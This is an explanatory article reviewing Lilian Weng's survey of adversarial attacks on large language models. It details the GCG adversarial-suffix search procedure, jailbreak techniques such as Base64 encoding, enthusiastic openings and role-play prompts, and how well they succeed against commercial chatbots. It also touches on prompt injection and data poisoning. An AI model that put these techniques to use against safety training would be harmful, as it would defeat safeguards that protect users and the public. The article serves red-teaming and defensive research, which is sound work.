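# Lilian Weng's "Adversarial Attacks on LLMs" (2023): what the survey covers and how its evidence has held up

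## The post, its author and the problem it describes

"Adversarial Attacks on LLMs" is a survey of ways to make large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text that their developers tried to prevent. Lilian Weng published it on her blog, Lil'Log, on 25 October 2023. At the time she led the safety systems team at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so part of her job was to stop the kind of attack she was describing. She explains other people's experiments and reports none of her own. Her reference list has 26 entries, at least nine of them from 2023. Entries 14 and 16 are the same paper from the AI company Anthropic, but entry 14 carries the identifier of a different paper, by Perez and colleagues.

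### The blog and its author

Weng has kept Lil'Log since 2017 and calls its contents her "learning notes". In an interview for OpenAI's *The power of continuous learning* (2022), she said she started it because she could no longer keep the papers she was reading organized, and because she thinks teaching something correctly is the best way to learn it. Her writing reflects that origin, as she moves quickly between formulas, expects readers to know some machine learning, and puts her own judgements in short asides.

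Weng came to the subject through her work on defending models. According to the same interview, she led OpenAI's Applied AI Research team from the start of 2021, where she worked on tests of how readily a language model writes hateful, sexual or violent text, and on a classifier to detect such text. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI* (2026) that she started the Safety Systems team after the launch of GPT-4, and that it had more than 80 people by the time she left. Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI employee had a heartfelt conversation with ChatGPT* (2023), published the month before the post, gives her title as head of safety systems. OpenAI (2024) used the same title when it put her on its board's safety and security committee in May 2024. She left the company in November 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology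 officer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* that she returned to OpenAI in July 2026 to work on using AI models to build better AI models.

Other people have used the post mostly for teaching. Sonawane's introductory article, *llm adversarial attacks 101*, adopts its categories and lists it first in the references. Colwell includes it among the research papers in a reading list on jailbreaks, although it is a blog post. There is also a Chinese translation, *大语言模型的对抗性攻击*, last updated in December 2024. In the research literature, *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks through Chain of Thought* (2024) lists the post among its references. This modest use is about what one would expect, since researchers who rely on a result usually cite the experiment rather than the survey that led them to it.

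### Safety training and what attackers do to it

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text. After this stage, the model will continue almost any text, including a request for something dangerous. Safety training comes next, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's answers, and further training makes the answers they prefer more probable. If the raters prefer answers that refuse harmful requests, the model learns to refuse them.

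A model trained to refuse certain requests is very likely to refuse them, but the probability depends on the exact text it receives. An adversarial attack is an input designed to exploit this and make the model produce output its developers tried to prevent. An attack that gets a chat model to comply with a request it learned to refuse is usually called a jailbreak. Developers also attack their own systems, or pay others to, so that they can find and fix failures, a practice they call red-teaming.

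### Why text is harder to attack than images

Weng points out that much of the groundwork on adversarial attacks concerned images. In a well-known example, which appears in a slide presentation from CSIRO (2023), Australia's national science agency, an image classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Adding a faint pattern of noise leaves the picture looking the same to a person, but the classifier then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

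The noise comes from a calculation. Training and attacking both make use of a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from some target. An attacker who wants the answer "gibbon" can define a loss that falls as "gibbon" becomes more probable. The gradient, which anyone holding the model's weights (the numbers that training has set) can compute, then estimates how a small change in the input would change that loss. In symbols, for an input $x$ and a small change $\delta$,

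$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L(x)\cdot\delta .$$

The approximation is good when $\delta$ is small, and for an image $\delta$ can be very small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and the attacker changes each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. No single change is visible, but their effects on the loss add up.

None of this carries over directly to text. An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but can't move a token 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". Each change replaces a whole token, and the formula above may give a poor estimate for such a large jump. Trying every possibility is infeasible, since even a small vocabulary of 10,000 tokens gives $10^{40}$ ways to fill ten positions. Readers can also see a changed word, while nobody notices a slightly changed pixel, so attacks on text need a vaguer standard than invisibility,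 such as keeping the meaning the same.

Weng attributes the difficulty to a "lack of direct gradient signals". Text does have a gradient in one sense, since the model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and one can compute how the loss would respond if those numbers changed. But changing them as the gradient indicates hardly ever produces the embedding of a real token. *LLM Security* (2025), a later survey, describes embedding space attacks, which avoid this problem by altering the embeddings directly. These attacks require a copy of the model, since a commercial chatbot accepts only text. Most of the gradient methods in Weng's post instead use the gradient to find tokens that somebody could type.

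### What the attacker is allowed to do

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see and change. Weng considers only attacks at inference time, when somebody uses the finished model. The model's weights are fixed, and the attacker can change only the input.

Weng distinguishes two levels of access to a model. White-box attackers know the model's weights, architecture and training process, though not necessarily all the training data, so they can compute gradients. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and see the outputs. Weng writes that white-box access is possible only for open-source models. This is true for outsiders unless they steal the weights, but a company also has white-box access to its own models and can use gradient methods to test them before release.

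Keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than it seems to, because an attack built on one model sometimes transfers to another. Someone can compute an attack on a model with public weights and then send the result to a commercial model whose weights are secret. Much of the alarm about gradient attacks in 2023 depended on how often this works, which is an empirical question.

### What counts as success

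For a classifier, success has a crisp definition. Let $f$ be a spam filter and $x$ a message that it correctly marks as spam. The attacker looks for an altered message $x_{\text{adv}}$, barely different from $x$, for which

$$f(x_{\text{adv}}) \neq f(x).$$

*Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) also covers the stricter goal of getting the model to output a particular wrong label $y'$, so that $f(x_{\text{adv}}) = y'$. In both cases, a program can compare two labels and report the result many thousands of times without human supervision.

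A generative model returns text $y$ sampled from a distribution $p(\cdot \mid x)$ that depends on the input $x$. An attack succeeds if $y$ violates the safe behaviour that the developers built into the model, and somebody has to judge whether it does. Suppose a publisher trains a chatbot never to reveal the murderer in a new detective novel. An attacker might get it to answer "Certainly, it was the gardener" when the murderer was the doctor, in which case the chatbot has failed to refuse but hasn't revealed the secret. Or the chatbot might name nobody but give hints that would let half of all readers guess the murderer. Reasonable judges could disagree about whether the attack succeeded in either case.

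Results also vary by chance, so the same input may draw a refusal on one attempt and the doctor's name on the next. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the forbidden output. That figure depends on the attack, the judge and how they count repeated tries. Weng thinks judging requires either human review or a very high-quality classifier. Success rates from different papers therefore cannot be compared without checking how each was scored, and this problem affects most of the numbers in her survey.

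### Five families of attack

Weng sorts the attacks into five families and gives each a level of access.

| Family | Access, according to Weng | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Token manipulation | Black-box | Changes a few words, for instance to synonyms, so that the meaning stays and the model's answer goes wrong |
| Gradient-based attacks | White-box | Uses gradients to search for tokens that push the model towards a chosen output |
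| Jailbreak prompting | Black-box | Writes instructions, by hand and by rule of thumb, that get round the refusal |
| Human red-teaming | Black-box | Has people try to break the model, with or without software to help them |
| Model red-teaming | Black-box | Has one language model write attacks on another |

Gradient-based attacks take up the most space in the post. They include the adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that a search procedure chooses and the attacker adds to the end of a request. Zou and colleagues had made this attack famous three months earlier.

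The five families in Weng's table overlap. Three describe techniques and two describe who carries out the attack, so a jailbreak prompt that a person writes during a company's safety test belongs in both the third and fourth rows. The access labels are also imprecise. Weng classifies human red-teaming as black-box, but one of the tools she describes there, from *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022), computes a gradient to highlight the words that matter most to a classifier, which requires access to the classifier's weights. The table works best as a guide to methods and should not be used to count attacks.

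Later papers classify attacks differently. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) keeps the split between white-box and black-box attacks and makes it the main division. It then separates white-box attacks that use gradients from those that use logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities for the next token. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal: obtaining private data, causing wrong answers, stopping a service from working, or producing harmful content. Under that scheme, nearly everything in Weng's post counts as producing harmful content, though some of the older work on classifiers counts as causing wrong answers. Sorting by goal is more useful to a security team that wants to know what it stands to lose, while Weng's classification is better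 for understanding how an attack works.

The field has also grown a lot. The taxonomy in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) has 507 entries and, like Weng's post, covers only attacks at inference time. Comparing that number with Weng's five types of attack is not quite fair, because a language model compiled the later catalogue paper by paper, with instructions to list specific attacks and leave out broad categories. Still, a 33-minute read could no longer cover the subject in as much detail as Weng's post did.

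### What the post leaves out

One of two topics Weng sets aside at the start is the poisoning of training data. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* describes the typical case, a backdoor. The attacker puts examples containing a trigger, such as an odd combination of characters, into a dataset and shares it online. A model trained on that dataset behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. That paper counts backdoors as adversarial attacks, so it uses the term more broadly than Weng does. Her threat model excludes them because poisoning happens before the weights are fixed.

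The other omitted topic is the extraction of training data, where an attacker gets a model to recite private or copyrighted text from its training data. Weng seems to have left it out for convenience, since the threat model gives no reason to exclude it. Extraction takes place at inference time, and *LLM Security* lists it among the attacks on deployed models, along with membership inference, which means finding out whether a given record was in the training data. Weng's definition of a successful attack also mentions leaks of private information and training data, and she later describes an experiment in which one model wrote questions to draw phone numbers and home addresses out of another.

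She also gives only one short paragraph to models that form part of a larger system, noting that access to outside tools and proprietary information raises the risk. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), published the same month, devotes more space to models that take images as well as text and to models embedded in other software, on the grounds that each connection gives an attacker something new to exploit.

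The post ends with a short section on defences, "Peek into Mitigation". Weng says she is "not trying to be comprehensive" and that the subject needs a post of its own. The next five posts on Lil'Log, up to May 2025, were about other subjects.

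## Experiments that search for attacks using a model's weights

Weng's technical account starts with attacks on classifiers and ends with the adversarial suffixes of 2023. The methods build on one another, and the last, which alarmed people most, adds few new techniques.

### Finding and replacing the words that matter

TextFooler, an attack on classifiers that Jin, Jin and colleagues presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), starts by looking for the words on which the label depends. It deletes each word $w_i$ from the text $X$ in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence $F_y$ in the correct label $y$ falls:

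$$I_{w_i} = F_y(X) - F_y(X_{\setminus w_i}).$$

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that "a delightful film" is a positive review and only 60% confident about "a film". The score of "delightful" is then the difference, 0.35. If deleting the word also changes the label, a second term raises the score. TextFooler tries to replace the highest-scoring words first. For each word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and discards those that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much according to an automatic measure. It then picks a substitute that flips the label or, if none does, the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label.

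Jin and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model from Google that they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attack cut its accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in a review of average length.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) follows the same plan, but it masks each word instead of deleting it and uses a second copy of BERT to generate replacements that fit the context. On the same kind of reviews, it cut accuracy to 11.4% while changing 4.4% of the words, and it needed 454 queries per review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler. A replacement can fit the context but have the wrong meaning, since "bad" fits most places where "good" does, so Li and colleagues filter out antonyms when the task is to judge sentiment.

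Weng classifies both methods as black-box attacks, which she defines as attacks where the attacker sees only the model's output. But both methods also need the numerical scores behind that output. If a service returned only the word "positive", neither method could rank words this way.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

With the weights in hand, an attacker can replace hundreds of queries with one calculation. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each character as a list of zeros with a single one marking its place in the alphabet. Swapping character $a$ for character $b$ at position $i$ changes two entries in that list, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. The first-order formula that works for images then gives an estimate of the change in the loss:

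$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give all these derivatives, so the attacker can rank every swap at every position at once. In one example, a classifier labeled a news story about Soweto's hundredth birthday "World" with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the label to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. When the search could change up to 10% of an article's characters, it made the classifier mislabel more than nine in ten articles with at least 90% confidence.

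Attacks that changed whole words were harder to find. Under rules meant to preserve the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues found successful attacks for only 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labeled correctly.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, gave up the idea of editing a particular text. They looked for a short trigger $t$ that pushes the model towards a chosen label $\tilde y$ when someone attaches it to any input $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

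$$\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[L(\tilde y, f(t; x))\right].$$

The search starts from filler text such as "the the the". It then averages the gradient over a batch of inputs, uses HotFlip's estimate to shortlist replacements for each trigger token, and keeps the combinations with the lowest loss.

In one test, a model had to classify pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Putting the word "nobody" before the second sentence cut accuracy on the "follows" pairs from about 90% to below 1%. Accuracy fell from 90.88% to 0.50% even for a model that Wallace and colleagues had not used in the search. The same method lowered accuracy on contradictions by only 10 to 20 points. Wallace and colleagues connect this pattern with known biases in the dataset, which the models had learned as shortcuts. That would also explain why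 the attack worked on the model left out of the search, since all three models were trained on the same sentence pairs.

The post describes two other methods that vary the search. One is GBDA (Guo et al., 2021), which replaces each token with a probability distribution over the vocabulary, so that the attacker can adjust the probabilities by gradient descent and then sample real tokens from them. Penalties keep the text fluent and close to its original meaning, but the method can only replace tokens, not add or delete them.

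ARCA (Jones et al., 2023) searches for a prompt and an output together, such as a French prompt that the model continues in English. It changes one token at a time. For each change, it shortlists candidates using gradients averaged over several random tokens, then scores the shortlist exactly.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Researchers attacking classifiers had to keep their texts sensible, because a spam filter that mislabels gibberish hasn't made much of a mistake. But a chatbot that should refuse a request should refuse it whatever else the message contains. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) suspect that the habit of thinking about classifiers is part of why nobody had made attacks on refusals work earlier. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the request unchanged and searches for an adversarial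 suffix to put after it.

Take the publisher's chatbot and its detective novel again. The attacker asks for the murderer's name and chooses a target opening $y^*$, such as "Sure, here is the name of the murderer". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its answer this way, given the whole prompt $x$ including the suffix:

$$L(x) = -\log p(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y^*_i \mid x, y^*_1, \ldots, y^*_{i-1}),$$

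where $H$ is the number of tokens in the opening. If the opening has a probability of one in 10,000, the loss is 9.2, and at one in two it is 0.7. The attacker doesn't need to know the murderer's name, and relies on the model's tendency to carry on as it has begun. The target repeats the request because a bare "Sure" would also reward a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless.

The search begins with 20 arbitrary tokens and repeats four steps:

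1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each of the 20 positions, and list the $k = 256$ tokens at each position that should lower the loss most.
2. Draw $B = 512$ candidate suffixes at random from these lists, each differing from the current suffix in one token.
3. Run the model on every candidate and compute its exact loss.
4. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

The gradient only narrows down the candidates, because it poorly estimates the effect of replacing a whole token. Step 4 takes the best of the 512 candidates even if the current suffix was better, so the loss can rise from one round to the next.

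The lists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps. The search checks a tenth of them, 512, in each round, for a total of 256,000 evaluations of the model over 500 rounds. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, trying every swap would take 640,000 evaluations in a single round, two and a half times as many as the entire GCG run.

These figures are for one request. A universal suffix, which is meant to work when appended to many different requests, takes more computation because the search must calculate each candidate's loss on every request. Zou and colleagues sum the gradients and losses across requests, but they start with one request and add the next only once the suffix works on all the current ones. With 25 requests, the search can take up to 6.4 million evaluations.

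GCG is most similar to AutoPrompt (Shin et al., 2020). AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and uses all 512 checks there, whereas GCG spreads them over the 20 positions. The change looks minor and requires no extra checks.

### Results on open models

To measure success, Zou and colleagues wrote AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 requests for harmful behaviour. They searched for a universal suffix on 25 of the requests and tested it on 100 others. The two targets were Vicuna-7B, an open chat model trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had received much more thorough safety training.

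On Vicuna, GCG and AutoPrompt each succeeded on 98% of the held-out behaviours. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 84% and AutoPrompt on 35%. GBDA's success rates were 6% on Vicuna and 0% on Llama 2. Oddly, suffixes that GCG tailored to single requests worked on only 56% of behaviours on Llama 2, well below the 84% for its universal suffix.

The 84% comes from a single suffix, and later experiments suggest it was a good one. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, ran GCG three times on each of several models. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the increase in the share of harmful answers was low on average and varied widely between runs. On the 13-billion-weight version, three suffixes raised that share by an average of four percentage points. Their set-up differed in several ways, including a 24-hour limit on each search and a classifier instead of the usual check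 for refusal phrases (researchers disagree about how to judge success).

Meade and colleagues also used more varied requests, because AdvBench is repetitive, with 25 instructions containing the word "bomb". When held-out requests resemble the training requests, a suffix looks more general than it is. Even so, on models with weaker safety training, suffixes that worked at all also worked on requests from quite different domains, including hate speech.

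### Transfer to commercial chatbots

GCG became famous for its results on models whose weights Zou and colleagues did not have. They built suffixes using two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and sent them to commercial systems with 388 harmful requests. The percentages below come from the table of transfer results in the six-author version of the paper.

| Model | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of several suffixes |
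|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The same version gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in its running text, and "up to 84%" for the two models in its introduction. Because these figures differ, a citation needs to specify which one it uses.

The last column also needs care because Zou and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. Three were short, and the fourth was made by joining them together. For PaLM-2, Google's model, they also sampled eight answers per prompt and counted any success, so each request had up to 32 chances. This is a reasonable way to model a persistent attacker, who can try as often as the service allows, but the middle column is a better guide to how often a given suffix works.

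### Does distillation explain the transfer?

Weng notes that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which she calls "essentially distillation", the training of one model to imitate another. On this view, an attack on Vicuna is close to a white-box attack on GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues had offered the same explanation, and GPT-3.5 does have the highest figure in their table. But the suffixes also worked on PaLM-2 and Claude 1, and Vicuna wasn't trained on answers from either, so distillation can't be the whole explanation.

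Zou and colleagues proposed training similar imitations of Claude or GPT-4 to see whether attacks on those models improve. They partly tested this idea by building suffixes on Llama models that had learned from Claude's answers. These suffixes did better than the alternatives, but they reported the average over a group of commercial models, so the result doesn't show whether attacks on Claude in particular improved, as the hypothesis predicts.

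Meade and colleagues studied 13 open models and found that suffixes transferred erratically between them. Suffixes hardly ever transferred to models trained with RLHF or similar preference methods. The average gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B, and suffixes did not transfer even between the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues also rebuilt suffixes from the original combinations of source models. With these they reproduced the original success on GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4.

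They also made an imitation of their own by training the base version of Llama 2 on the chat version's answers. It refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the chat version, but GCG broke it within a few steps, so it had not picked up the chat version's resistance to attack. An imitation can therefore be a poor guide to how hard the original model is to break, even if it helps show which attacks will work.

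Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) provided better support for Weng's explanation in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, running a test close to the proposed one on open models. They trained three student models on the answers that teachers from other model families gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained each student on its own refusals, so that it would keep the ability to refuse, but never on a teacher's answer to a harmful request.

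Angell and colleagues measured similarity by finding which prompts in a large set each model represents as close neighbours. The score is the overlap between two models' lists of neighbours, from 0 to 1. For one pair, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42 during training. GCG suffixes built on the trained students worked better on the teachers than suffixes built on the same students before training. This is evidence that similarity helps attacks transfer, not just that the two are correlated, though it covers three pairs of models and no commercial target.

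Similarity between models doesn't fully explain why suffixes transfer. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked on Alibaba's Qwen more often than the reverse. Two models are equally similar in both directions, so similarity alone can't account for that difference.

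Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four open models and looked at the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones gives a "refusal direction" $v$. If $a_p$ is the activation for a prompt $p$ and $a_{p+s}$ the activation once a suffix $s$ follows it, the suffix's push away from refusal is

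$$\Delta = \langle a_p, v\rangle - \langle a_{p+s}, v\rangle.$$

A larger push was associated with more success on new prompts in all four models, while similarity of meaning between the old and new prompts mattered little. When Ball and colleagues changed the search to reward this push, success on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% of prompt–suffix pairs. The gain fits their account, but a suffix built for one request still seldom worked on another.

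In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) reached a compatible result using a different approach. They found that the suffixes that work on many requests are those that most strongly dominate the information reaching the last tokens before the answer.

Weng was right that training one model on another's answers makes attacks on the first more likely to work on the second. But attacks also transfer between models without such training, and transfer depends heavily on the particular suffix and on how developers trained the target.

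### Evidence about deployed models

A successful white-box attack proves that at least one input defeats the tested model's safety training. This gives the company that owns the weights direct evidence about the model it is about to release, and that evidence holds even if the model behaves well in ordinary use.

A failed search is much weaker evidence, because the search may have missed attacks that exist. GCG's poor results on the larger Llama 2 might mean that few effective suffixes exist or that GCG is bad at finding them. Search methods have kept improving. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed white-box attacks that beat more than 30 existing ones, mostly by recombining published methods.

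The operator of a commercial chatbot can also surround the model with hidden instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, or a check that rejects random-looking suffixes for their high perplexity. Zou and colleagues suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface, which the API lacked, had made their attack less successful there. Operators can also change the system without telling anyone, which is one reason Meade and colleagues based their conclusions on open models. Zou and colleagues had warned the companies before publishing and expected their printed examples to stop working. Their transfer figures are for particular 2023 releases, such as the March versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and somebody would have to repeat the attack on a later system to find out whether they still hold.

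## Tests by people and by other models

People have shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT online since its release, and most found them by trial and error, without access to the model's weights. Weng takes her explanation of why such prompts work from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two causes.

### Why safety training fails

Wei and colleagues call the first cause competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can set these objectives against each other, for example by telling the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic yes. That instruction is harmless in itself, so the model tends to follow it, and a refusal is then a very unlikely continuation. (GCG searches for a suffix that produces the same kind of opening.) An attacker can also forbid the phrases that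 refusals usually contain.

To test this explanation, Wei and colleagues made small changes to the prompts. GPT-4 answered 7 of 32 harmful requests when the prompt used the enthusiastic opening, and 2 when it used "Hello!" instead. It answered 8 when given a list of rules against refusing, and none when those rules were reversed. The numbers are small, but the paired prompts are so alike that the differences support the explanation fairly well.

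The second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a very wide range of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. For instance, GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters, digits and a few symbols, but its safety training probably included few requests written that way. It answered 34% of the harmful requests in the main Base64 test. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the input, so in this case the more capable model was easier to attack.

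In her examples of this second cause, Weng wrongly describes Pig Latin as replacing sensitive words with synonyms, such as "pilfer" for "steal". Pig Latin moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", so "steal" becomes "ealstay". Wei and colleagues list Pig Latin and synonym replacement as separate techniques.

Their main experiment used 30 prompting methods, including a control that left the request unchanged. The 32 requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, so both companies could have trained their models against similar ones. The researchers read the answers themselves and counted an attack as successful if the answer was on topic.

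| Prompt | GPT-4 (% answered) | Claude v1.3 (% answered) |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3 | 0 |
| Enthusiastic opening | 22 | 0 |
| Base64 | 34 | 38 |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75 | 0 |
| Largest combination of techniques | 94 | 81 |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100 | 100 |

They then tried the best attacks on 317 new requests, which they did not read until they had collected the models' answers. The largest combination of attacks succeeded on 93% of the requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

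Claude's score for role-play was zero, but it also refused a harmless question in the same format, so it seems to have learned to reject the format itself. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retested several of these prompts on nine models and found something similar. Meta's Llama 3 answered 39% of the paper's forbidden questions when asked directly, and none when the popular role-play prompt was used.

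Their results also fit the idea of mismatched generalisation, which implies that an attack that depends on an ability should work better on models that have it. A combination that included Base64 succeeded on 4% to 13% of questions with three weaker models (Vicuna, ChatGLM3 and PaLM-2), but on 74% with GPT-4 and 78% with DeepSeek-V3.

The evidence for both causes is still indirect, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. The researchers' strongest attacks also exploit both causes at once, so a high success rate doesn't show which one made the attack work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair "a prominent hypothesis" and tries to refine it by examining which kinds of language each training stage covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests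 the second cause by combining techniques that a model can resist individually.

Weng also mentions prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as a web page. Greshake and colleagues (2023) observed in *Compromising Real-World LLM-Integrated Applications with Indirect Prompt Injection* that the hidden text may only need to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps itself.

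### People as attackers

Researchers paid people to attack chatbots well before ChatGPT. For the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset (Xu et al., 2021), crowdworkers tried to make fairly small chatbots say something offensive in about 5,000 conversations.

Anthropic's much larger study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), collected 38,961 attacks from 324 American crowdworkers. At each turn of a conversation, the worker chose the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks, and a few filled in templates to get through more paid tasks.

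Ganguli and colleagues also used the workers' choices to train a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is. They used this model to build two kinds of safer chatbot. One generated 16 replies and kept the two with the best scores. The other was trained with RLHF, with the preference model's score as the reward.

Weng reports that the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew (from 2.7 billion to 52 billion weights in this study). The preference model's scores show this trend, but the workers' ratings don't clearly show it. RLHF had trained these chatbots to raise the preference model's scores, so the trend may partly reflect larger chatbots being better at earning high scores. The chatbots that picked from 16 replies were the hardest to attack, though Ganguli and colleagues thought they often stayed harmless by being evasive.

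The workers' ratings are also noisy enough that they could hide a real trend. Three reviewers re-rated the success of 1,000 of the attacks, and their agreement with each other and the original worker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised agreement to 0.49.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose a narrower task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Contractors attacked a classifier that was meant to reject any story continuation in which a character got hurt. They had to write an injury that the classifier would miss, and other people checked that the injury was really there. Software helped the contractors by highlighting influential words and suggesting replacements.

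Weng gives the main result, that the software cut the average time per successful example from 20 minutes to 13. She leaves out that after Ziegler and colleagues trained the classifier on the examples they had collected, finding a new one took 44 minutes without the software and 26 with it. Attack time is useful because it measures how much work a defence adds even when people can still get past it. But these figures are for a classifier with one clearly defined job, and a chatbot can fail in far more ways.

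### One model attacks another

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the attacker in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their target was a DeepMind chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights. It had a written prompt describing how to behave but no safety training of the kind ChatGPT has. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. A second copy of Gopher continues a numbered list of questions to ask someone, until it has produced 500,000 different questions.
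2. The chatbot answers each question $x$ with a reply $y$.
3. A classifier gives each reply a score $r(x,y)$, its estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive.

Most of the questions were innocent, yet the classifier marked 3.7% of the replies as offensive, or 18,444 in all.

Perez and colleagues then tried three ways of getting more failures per question. The simplest, few-shot sampling, puts five earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples. It chooses them at random with weights

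$$w(x) \propto e^{r(x,y)/\tau}, \qquad \tau = 0.1.$$

A question whose reply scored 0.9 is therefore $e^{8}$, or about 2,980, times as likely to be reused as one whose reply scored 0.1. If the 3.7% of questions that failed all scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.1, the failures would make up 99% of the examples. Even so, the new questions were about as varied as the old ones, probably because there were thousands of failures to draw on.

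The second method fine-tunes the attacker on the questions that worked. It produced about as many offensive replies as few-shot sampling, with less variety.

The third is reinforcement learning, which rewards the attacker when the classifier scores a reply as offensive. Left alone, the attacker could settle on a single successful question and repeat it, so Perez and colleagues added a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_r \,\|\, p_0).$$

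Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the loss, which falls as the attacker's reward rises. The KL divergence measures how far the attacker's probabilities for the next token, $p_r$, have moved from their starting values, $p_0$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, more than 40% of the replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Training had led the attacker to ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, which usually drew an offensive reply. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the questions were roughly as effective and as varied as the human-written ones in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset.

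Two later methods in Weng's post change how the attacker gets its feedback. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper and colleagues (2023) sample the target model's outputs, have people label them, and train a classifier on those labels so that the classifier fits that model's particular failures. FLIRT (Mehrabi et al., 2023) repeatedly updates the examples in the attacker's prompt with attacks that a classifier has marked as successful, without any training.

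Casper and colleagues also trained classifiers on labels from GPT-3.5. These labels differed from the human ones on almost half the examples, but the two sets produced about equally accurate classifiers. Weng concludes that models could replace human annotators. Given how often the labels disagreed, it could equally be that neither set was very good.

### When the attacker fools the classifier

Weng warns that any classifier makes mistakes and reinforcement learning is good at finding them, so a successful attack may turn out to be "just … an attack on the classifier". She adds an objection from others that if a classifier is good enough to train an attacker, developers could use it directly to filter training data or block bad replies.

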